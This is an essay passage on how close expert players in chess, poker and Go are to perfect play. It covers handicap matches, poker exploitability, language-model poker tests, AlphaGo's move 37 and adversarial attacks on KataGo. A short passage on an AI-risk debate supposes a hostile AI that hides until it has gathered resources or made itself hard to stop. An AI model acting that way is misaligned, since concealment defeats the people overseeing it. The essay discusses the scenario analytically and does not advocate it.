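In Go, the weaker player receives a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the opponent's first move. Traditional handicaps go up to nine stones, and among amateurs one stone makes up for a difference of roughly one rank. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, one of the world's strongest professionals, a two-stone handicap and beat him.

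That game shows that two stones can be too few for a top professional. Finding the handicap that would produce an even match would take a long series of games at different handicaps and time limits. As in chess, a program trained to exploit human mistakes might give more stones and still win than one trained only to find the best move against a strong reply.

### What the extra queen might stand for

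titotal ran his experiment to answer an argument about AI. Robert Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replied that the amateur can win if the grandmaster starts with too little, and that people might have a similar advantage in resources if they discovered a hostile AI early. He grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all help the more intelligent side.

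A commenter on the essay objected that a weak AI would stay hidden until it had acquired enough resources or made itself hard to stop. In chess terms, the commenter disputes that humans would ever begin the game with an extra queen. Handicap matches cannot settle this dispute, because both players know from the start that they are opponents and can see every piece.

The Leela results weaken titotal's example more than his general point. Queen odds were a much smaller obstacle than Stockfish's losses suggested, at least in fast games, so one system's failure to overcome a disadvantage is poor evidence that no system could. Yet Leela had advantages that an AI might lack in a conflict with people. Its developers could generate hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of human players, under rules that never changed, and losing did them no harm.

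People can also prepare. Navara studied the program, chose simple positions and won convincingly, although a year later much stronger players were losing fast games with a larger head start. His advantage in resources gave him time to learn how the program won, but it also gave the program's developers a chance to learn from his games.

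## Poker: small edges, luck and the cost of being exploitable

The standard of perfect play used for chess and checkers doesn't work for poker, because players hide their cards. The value of a bet depends on what the opponent thinks it means. Opponents will fold to a player who bets only with strong cards and call one who bluffs all the time. Good players therefore mix their actions in careful proportions and aim for a good average over many hands, since luck can decide any single one.

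Poker programs now beat top professionals, but by margins that look small. In the best-known match, the program won about a seventh of a minimum bet per hand. Whether that gain is small depends on how many hands people play and whether the program was designed to exploit its opponents' mistakes or only to avoid making its own.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. An opponent facing a player who does this will win, lose and draw equally often on average, whatever they choose.

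Now suppose the loser of each game pays the winner one point, and someone chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two options 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average profit of 0.1 points. Exploitability measures this weakness. If v is the value of the game, meaning a player's average result when both sides play an equilibrium, then

exploitability = v − average result against the opponent best suited to beat the strategy.

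The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so this player's exploitability is 0.1. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and the equilibrium strategy has 0.

The equilibrium player breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A player who switched to paper would beat that opponent every game. But a player who always plays paper is exploitable too, because the opponent can switch to scissors.

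### A poker game with three cards

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. The two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without betting. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and if he or she bets, the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

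A player with the king should always call a bet, and a player with the jack never should. The difficult decisions are how often to bluff with the jack and how often to call with the queen.

Suppose the first player always checks, and the second player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability b. A first player who has the queen and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 chips from a jack and loses 2 to a king. Calling and folding are equally good when

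(2b − 2) / (1 + b) = −1,

which gives b = 1/3. If the second player bluffs more often than that, the first player should always call with the queen, and if less often, always fold.

A similar calculation shows how often the first player should call with the queen. Let c be the probability that they call. A second player with the jack loses 1 chip by checking, while bluffing gives an average result of −1 + (1 − 3c)/2. The two are equal when c = 1/3. If the first player calls less often, bluffing is better than checking.

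| Card | First player | Second player after a check | Second player after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Checks, then folds to a bet | Bets 1/3 of the time | Folds |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet 1/3 of the time | Checks | Calls 1/3 of the time |
| King | Checks, then calls a bet | Bets | Calls |

The first player also has equilibrium strategies that sometimes bet, but they all give the same average result. The next table shows the calculation of that result for the strategies above.

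| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely, and their results add up to −1/3, so the value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand. The second player has the advantage of seeing what the first player does before acting. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, even the most skilled first player can't do better than −1/18 on average. If the players take turns going first, the disadvantage cancels out, and a player who uses the equilibrium strategy in both positions can't lose on average.

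Whether the equilibrium player wins depends on the kind of mistakes the opponent makes. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) define an expected-value mistake as a choice that loses chips against a perfect opponent. In Kuhn poker, one such mistake is checking with the king after the first player checks. A second player who always does this loses the whole advantage of going second, and the average result becomes 0.

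A player makes a frequency mistake by using the right actions in the wrong proportions. A second player who never bluffs with the jack makes such a mistake, but a first player who keeps to the equilibrium doesn't profit from it and still averages −1/18. To profit, the first player must leave the equilibrium and fold every queen when the second player bets. That raises the average to 0, a gain of 1/18. But if the second player notices and starts bluffing with every jack, the first player's average falls to −1/6. This is 1/9 worse than at equilibrium, so trying to exploit a mistake can lose more than it gains.

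### Four programs and their margins

The programs below play Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and shares five public ones, with four rounds of betting. In the two-player game, one player must put in a "big blind" before each hand and the other a "small blind" of half that size. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, the average of the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500). *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin.

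| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Program's winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Two players, fixed bets | Visitors to a website | 3.56 million | 170 |
| DeepStack (2017) | Two players, no limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus (2017) | Two players, no limit | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six players, no limit | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 |

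All four use versions of counterfactual regret minimisation. A program starts by playing at random against itself. It works out how much better each alternative action would have done and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

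Cepheus plays limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that 200 computers ran for 68.5 days to reduce its exploitability to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Even a perfect opponent who knew its entire strategy would win no more than that on average.

The solution supports some expert opinions and contradicts others. Players had disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by calling instead of raising, and Cepheus almost never opens with a call. As the dealer, it also almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, although some strong players do so with many hands. When it isn't the dealer, it plays weaker cards than most people would. These are all changes in how often to use familiar actions.

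Bowling and colleagues measured how good players did against Cepheus, using the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked players on half of their hands and measured results on the other half, to avoid mistaking lucky players for good ones. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb per hand.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which gives the two-player game more than 10^160 decision points. Earlier programs solved a simplified version that treated similar cards and similar bets as identical. DeepStack instead calculates a new strategy at every decision. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows.

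DeepStack won about two thirds as much per hand as a player loses by always folding, but its opponents may not have been at their best. Only 11 of the 33 professionals completed the 3,000 hands that Moravčík and colleagues requested, and only the top three won prizes, the largest of them 5,000 Canadian dollars. Brown and Sandholm also note in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game.

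Brown and Sandholm's own program, Libratus, played four professionals who did. They shared $200,000, most of which depended on their results. Libratus follows a precomputed plan in the early rounds and works out a more detailed strategy during the later ones. Each night it also computed responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often but its plan covered poorly. It beat all four over 20 days. HPCwire's *Carnegie Mellon AI Beats Top Poker Pros* puts its final lead at $1,766,250 in chips.

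Equilibrium play no longer guarantees against losing when a game has more than two players. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains this with a game in which players choose points on a ring, each trying to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a point from a different equilibrium, the points will probably not be evenly spaced.

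They therefore judged their six-player program, Pluribus, by whether it beat people. It uses a fixed strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponents. The main computation took eight days and would have cost about $144 on rented computers. All 13 professionals in the main test had won more than $1 million at poker, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won by 48 mbb per hand.

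The fall in margins from 492 to 147 to 48 mbb doesn't show that returns to better play diminished, because the opponents became stronger and the last figure comes from a different game. Libratus clearly improved on earlier programs, beating Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the previous year's computer competition, by 63 mbb per hand.

### How many hands separate skill from luck

The standard deviation measures how widely the results of individual hands vary. Bowling and colleagues estimate it at about 5 big blinds per hand for limit hold'em. In the DeepStack matches, the 95% margin of error was ±220 mbb over 44,852 hands, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand for no-limit.

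The number of hands needed to tell an edge from luck is

n = (z × standard deviation / edge)²,

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% standard. An edge of 147 mbb per hand requires (1.96 × 24,000 / 147)², or about 102,000 hands. Even then, a player with exactly that edge would pass the test only about half the time, because bad luck could pull the result below the threshold.

The table applies the formula to several edges. It also gives the chance of being ahead after a day of 1,000 hands and a year of 250,000, and the average winnings over a 20-year career of 5 million hands.

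| Edge (mbb per hand) | Hands needed | Ahead after a day | Ahead after a year | Career winnings (big blinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 million | 51% | 58% | 50,000 |
| 50 | 885,000 | 53% | 85% | 250,000 |
| 147 | 102,000 | 58% | 99.9% | 735,000 |
| 486 | 9,400 | 74% | Over 99.9% | 2.43 million |

With a big blind of $10, an edge of 50 mbb is worth 50 cents per hand and $2.5 million over the career, before any fees. An edge of 10 mbb is worth $500,000 on average, but about 18% of players with that edge would still lose money over their careers. These totals assume that opponents keep playing for the same stakes and don't improve.

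An edge that hardly affects one day's result can therefore be decisive over a year. By these figures, a specialist playing 1,000 hands a day against Libratus would finish ahead on about two days in five, whereas a top chess player almost never beats a strong engine. This difference doesn't prove that poker professionals are closer to perfect play than chess professionals are, because chance lets the weaker player win much more often in poker.

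Moravčík and colleagues corrected for luck by estimating how much the cards and DeepStack's own random choices had changed each result. This reduced the margin of error from ±220 to ±40 mbb per hand, which would otherwise have required 30 times as many hands. The correction lowered DeepStack's overall win rate only slightly, to 486 mbb per hand, but changed some individual results greatly. Martin Sturc won 515 mbb per hand over 3,000 hands, but after the correction he was losing 70. That was still the best result among the players who finished, and it was too close to zero to be sure that DeepStack was better than him.

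Pluribus's result also depends on such a correction. Even if the standard deviation had been only 10 big blinds per hand, the uncorrected margin of error over 10,000 hands would have been almost ±200 mbb per hand, four times its winnings.

Bowling and colleagues used similar reasoning to decide when limit hold'em was "essentially" solved. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. Even then, an edge of about 1 mbb per hand might be indistinguishable from luck. Cepheus' exploitability is just below that level, so further improvement could make no practical difference to a human trying to beat it.

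### What the best-suited opponent could win

A program that plays near equilibrium profits from its opponents' expected-value mistakes but mostly not from their frequency mistakes. Its winnings can therefore greatly understate how much a player better adapted to those opponents could win. Bowling and colleagues measured both amounts for older limit poker programs.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to the best-suited opponent (mbb per hand) |
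|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 11 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, and it lost only 22 mbb per hand to nearly perfect play, less than half of what professionals call a sizable margin. This suggests that the best limit players may also have been close to optimal. The inference is weak, because one player can beat another and still do worse against a third, but this is some of the best evidence from poker that experts already play almost as well as possible.

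Measured by exploitability, however, Polaris was far from perfect. The opponent best suited to beat it would have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. A more exploitable program can also do better against Cepheus. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris, even though it was nearly twice as exploitable.

No-limit programs had much larger weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. That year's top three programs looked almost equally good, since the margin in every match between them was less than 24 mbb per hand.

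Lisý and Bowling built an attacker that could look up how often each program would take each action with every possible hand. After each action, the attacker updated the probabilities of the program's possible cards. It then chose the bet with the highest expected value, assuming for simplicity that nobody would bet again. It usually did much better if it waited until the last two rounds to bet, when it could estimate the program's cards more accurately.

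With 97.5% confidence, every program lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand to the attacker, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot, the runner-up, lost about 4,000, while Act1, which had finished behind it, lost about 3,300. A more sophisticated attacker might have won more. Much of the loss came from the programs treating similar cards as identical, a simplification that had made little difference when they played each other.

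When Moravčík and colleagues tried the same attack on DeepStack, the attacker lost at least 350 mbb per hand. This is good evidence that DeepStack avoided the earlier programs' worst weaknesses, but it doesn't show that DeepStack's play was close to perfect. In one of Lisý and Bowling's own tests, with a restricted set of bets, the attacker lost 536 mbb per hand to a program that the best possible opponent would have beaten by 90 mbb per hand.

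These attacks also depended on looking up the target's strategy, which an opponent in a real match must infer from the hands they see. Brown and Sandholm note that, outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with people. They designed Libratus mainly to avoid being exploited, because trying to exploit the professionals would have made it exploitable too. The professionals probed Libratus for weak spots, and their bets determined what its nightly updates repaired.

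Nobody has measured how exploitable the best professionals are, because that would require knowing what they would do with every possible hand. A better opponent might therefore win more from the specialists than the 147 mbb they lost to Libratus. Chess programs that give odds improved greatly once their developers trained them to provoke human mistakes. A poker program that modelled its opponents well might likewise win more than one that plays near equilibrium. But professionals could change their strategy in response, like the player in Kuhn poker who starts bluffing with every jack. Strong Go programs have also had weaknesses that ordinary matches didn't reveal.

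The evidence from poker suggests that the value of further improvement depends on the player's goal. Near an equilibrium, getting better soon stops mattering to a player who only wants to avoid losing. But a player who wants to win as much as possible from imperfect opponents may have much more to gain, and the best strategy then depends on how those opponents play.

### Language models and trained professionals

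General language models have improved quickly at poker but still play worse than programs built for the game. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues tested them against GTO Wizard AI, a program owned by their company, which sells poker training tools. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers corrected the results for luck.

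| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −160 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 |
| A program that always folds | −646 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| A program that plays at random | −2,849 |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, lost much more than it would have by folding every hand. The best model in the test lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4, but it still made some very basic mistakes. In about 2% of hands, it misread whether its two cards were of the same suit.

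The best model's loss looks close to the 147 mbb that specialists lost to Libratus, but the opponents were different programs. Provost and colleagues mention that strong professionals win around 50 mbb per hand, but that figure isn't directly comparable either, because professionals normally play against other people. The test therefore shows that the models were well behind GTO Wizard AI, but not how far behind the best humans they were.

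It probably also understates how much the models could lose. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit their habit of making some plays too often or too rarely. For example, GPT-5.3 reraised before the first public cards were dealt only with its very best hands, and an attentive opponent could fold when it did. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable.

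Smaller tests are less informative about overall strength. *Poker Arena* (2026) compared seven models over 1,000 hands in 50 tournaments and found that four of them led on at least one of its nine measures. Giving the models a memory of earlier play helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) played 50 deals twice, swapping the players' positions to remove some of the luck, for a total of 100 hands. By the formula above, neither 100 nor 1,000 hands would reliably reveal an edge of 50 mbb without a much stronger correction for luck.

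The title of *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers, which are programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies. This need not contradict the results against GTO Wizard AI, because a model with good instructions or outside tools may play much better than one without them.

People can study with solvers too, which may have narrowed the gap between professionals and machines since 2017. Testing this would require another long match, and Provost and colleagues note that few research groups can afford one, since top professionals expect to earn at least what they would make at their usual games. The 2017 gap is also uncertain, because the significance level that Brown and Sandholm report for Libratus implies a 95% range of roughly 70 to 225 mbb per hand. If professionals lost half as much in a new match, about 74 mbb per hand,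 that would still fall within this range.

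## Go and chess: new ideas or fewer mistakes

Poker programs beat professionals mostly by using familiar actions in better proportions. In Go and chess, programs have also played good moves that experts would have rejected, and people have since learned to play some of them. Superhuman Go programs can still lose to opponents that ordinary amateurs beat, so it is hard to argue that they are close to perfect play.

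### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones and removes it from the board by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

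Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally used this move against a stone on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo used it against a stone on the fourth line, so its stone was on the fifth. Professionals thought this was wrong because the opponent can answer by extending along the fourth line, which secures a lot of territory, while the attacker gets only influence over the centre, which may never turn into points. The commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying.

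AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and from that training it estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. It played the move anyway because its search, guided by what it had learned from playing itself, rated the resulting positions highly. AlphaGo won the game, but one win doesn't prove that the move was the best available.

Move 37 did not strictly require a new ability, since anyone could have put a stone there. Players already knew about fifth-line shoulder hits but had rejected them because they gave central influence less weight than AlphaGo did. After seeing the move work, professionals could explain it in their usual terms, and it became an accepted choice in human games. Play in the corners changed more. Teachers used to warn against invading a corner early at the point where the two third lines cross, because this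 gives the opponent a strong wall on the outside. Strong programs did it often, and within a couple of years professionals did too.

People can also play moves that programs fail to predict. In the fourth game, AlphaGo had also given Lee's move 78 an extremely low probability. It responded badly and lost.

### How professional play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both moves. The quality of the human move is

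quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where people seem to have learned most from machines.

The quality of professionals' opening play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Before the rise, professionals had reached the limit of what they were learning from each other, but not the limit of good play. A long plateau among experts is therefore weak evidence that they are near the optimum.

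To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. If that was move 10, the game scored 60 − 10, or 50. Scores had tended to fall over the decades, because every new game adds known sequences and makes it harder to play a new one early, but they rose after 2016. The next table, calculated from the study's regression, compares the quality of these first new moves with that of all other moves. It gives differences, in percentage points, from other moves played before superhuman AI.

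| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves, but afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. Their quality rose by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as that of other moves. Small gains accumulate over a game. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so gaining 0.6 points on each adds up to about 18 points. By KataGo's estimate, a player who improved that much would have a 68% chance of beating a previously equal opponent who had not improved.

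Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% rose as well. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have left every known sequence, and for replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had been played before 2016.

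These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show that every new sequence contained a new idea. The measure counts any unseen order of moves as new, however trivial the difference. KataGo's evaluations are also imperfect, and players who studied similar programs may have picked up its biases along with its strengths. Still, professionals could use what they had learned in positions they had never studied, so they must have understood some of it. The improvement after 2016 seems to have come from both new ideas and generally more accurate play.

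### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games, so its ideas did not come from people. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's neural network. The network acquired many of them around the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. Much of AlphaZero's strength may therefore come from making better use of ideas that people already had.

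Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the rest. The network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers treated a concept as a direction, v, in the space of these lists. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had found both a good line of play and worse alternatives, and looked for a direction such that

v · z(good line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

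at each step of the lines. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Suppose the network represents a position in the good line as (3, 1, 2) and one in the worse line as (1, 5, 2). The direction (1, 0, 0) then gives 3 for the first and 1 for the second, so it separates them. Of the directions that worked, the researchers preferred those that used few of the numbers, since these were more likely to stand for a single idea.

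Many directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and dropped the concept if this didn't improve its moves in other positions with the same concept. They then compared patterns in the network's responses to human games with patterns in its responses to AlphaZero's own games, and kept the concepts that the AlphaZero patterns described better. Passing this second filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero than of people, but someone may still have had the idea before.

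Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new positions than on the first set, although some improved much more than others. The paper also describes a case in which the teaching failed.

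With four players and few positions each, part of the improvement could be luck or practice with the format. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so the test shows that the grandmasters became better at predicting the program, not that they would win more games. But grandmasters have studied chess for most of their lives, and a short session with examples would hardly have helped if the ideas were entirely beyond them.

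The researchers dropped every concept that a weaker program failed to learn, which removed the ones people were also most likely to fail to learn. Their result shows that people can learn some unfamiliar ideas from a machine, but it gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's advantage they could acquire. Players who learn an idea must also apply it at the right moment, which in chess often takes more calculation than a person can do.

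By the definition in an earlier section, a difference between minds is one of quality if more time, teaching and information don't close it. Go professionals and the four grandmasters learned these ideas, so the ideas are poor examples of a difference in quality. They are good examples of a machine finding options that a whole profession had overlooked or dismissed, which people worried about AI have also predicted.

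### Winning moves that nobody can explain

Endgame tablebases seem a better candidate for play beyond human understanding. A tablebase gives a position's exact value and often the number of moves needed to win, but no reasons. Some of its wins take hundreds of moves, and for long stretches strong players can't see that the winning side is making progress. These wins are hard to understand but easy to check, like the 279-move win in checkers.

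Tablebases have also overturned expert opinion. For more than a century, textbooks taught that a knight could usually draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain formation. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the whole endgame and found that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. His calculation did not give players a simple method for winning.

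People can still sometimes learn from tablebases. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played an endgame with a queen against one of Thompson's tablebases, which had a rook. This was supposed to be an easy win for a grandmaster, but the tablebase defended in ways that looked unnatural, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. He studied the endgame, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

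An explanation usually works by showing which possibilities don't matter. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) shows how this can shorten a proof. In a life-and-death problem, the player must work out whether a group of stones can survive. A complete solution is a tree with an answer to every reply, but Go players can ignore most of the board because they can see that moves outside a certain area cannot affect the group. The hardest chess endgames may contain similar shortcuts that nobody has noticed, or they may contain none, in which case the full list of positions may be about as short as an explanation can get.

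If no shortcut exists, greater intelligence wouldn't help much either, except by supplying the memory and speed to work through the list. Tablebases show that correct play can be beyond human understanding, and they let a computer win positions that no person could. But they are weak evidence that a more intelligent mind would have concepts that people can't grasp, because computers build tablebases by working backwards from finished games, without any concept of why a move is good.

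### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Go programs kept improving long after they had surpassed the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, had beaten the version that played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. When Lee retired in 2019, he called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, defeated KataGo with programs that play Go badly. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it searched ahead. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

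The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing before KataGo's territory was secure. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The second attacker exploited a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

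The second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only slowly. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on expensive home computers.

But human amateurs beat the attacker. The ranking is therefore circular, with KataGo above professionals, amateurs above the attacker, and the attacker above KataGo. By the Elo formula, a 97% score would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, which plainly overstates its general strength. Elo predicts results well only when players who beat strong opponents also tend to beat weak ones.

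A person can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same attack against several other leading programs.

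### Defences that helped only in part

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer.

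| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searches per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training on prepared positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder, and a defended program usually beat the attackers it had trained against. New attackers still found variations that worked, nearly all based on a ring of stones. These variations look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to avoid. The defended programs seem to have learned particular examples instead of the general principle, which a beginner can learn from a short explanation.

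Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning through self-play. A program that misjudges rings plays against a copy that misjudges them in the same way, so neither side learns to build rings or attack them. That could also explain why programs from different developers share the weakness. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the other main explanation, the type of network, though a much larger vision transformer might still do better.

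Superhuman Go programs have weaknesses besides rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that wins without a ring, by getting KataGo to lose two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games against a late 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

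### How far from the optimum?

Perfect play has to work against every opponent, including one that plays strangely. The attacker plays so badly that KataGo must often have a winning position, which it then loses by missing something an amateur would see. A perfect player never loses a won position, so KataGo is far from perfect, even though no human professional can beat it by normal play.

Exploitability, the measure used for poker, gives a rough minimum for the distance from perfect play. If the players alternate colours, perfect play by both sides gives each an expected score of 0.5. The attacker scored 0.97 against the undefended KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. For the May 2024 version, the same calculation gives at least 0.06. It gives no minimum for the defender that lost 42% of its games, though losing so often to such weak play is still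 a clear sign of mistakes. These figures are minimums because a better attacker might win more.

KataGo may still be close to optimal in positions that arise between strong players, since it trained on those. Its weakness also doesn't mean that a more capable player would do much better in normal games. The attackers won by specialising, like the chess programs that learned to give odds, rather than through greater overall skill at Go.

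The weakness does undermine a common argument for a low ceiling, that a lack of defeats shows there is little room left for improvement. Professionals and many other players had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its problem with rings. The long run of draws in correspondence chess could also hide an undiscovered weakness, but it is better evidence than KataGo's record because correspondence players have days to look for a weakness and could win a world title by finding one. Wang and colleagues also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Training a program specifically to exploit Stockfish or Leela from the normal starting position would test the chess claim more directly than another championship of mostly drawn games.

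## From apes to humans: one threshold, or the first of several

The clearest example of a new kind of ability comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and humans have since produced algebra, vaccines and spacecraft. This is a difference of quality by the test that the new ideas in Go failed, because no amount of teaching would enable a chimpanzee to design any of these things.

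Whether another such gap could open above humans depends on what caused this one. If the cause was a bigger or better brain, a still better mind might open another. If it was language and the ability to build on other people's discoveries, a species may be able to take that step only once. Or humans may already be able to understand anything that can be understood. In that case, a machine could think faster than people, but people could eventually understand all of its ideas.

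### Small children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet learned to read or count at school. Ten tasks tested physical skills (space, quantities and causes), and six tested social skills (learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else sees or intends). If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

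| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to acquire nearly everything else that is distinctively human. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general intelligence factor, and they reject the idea that humans differ from apes simply by having "more cerebral horsepower".

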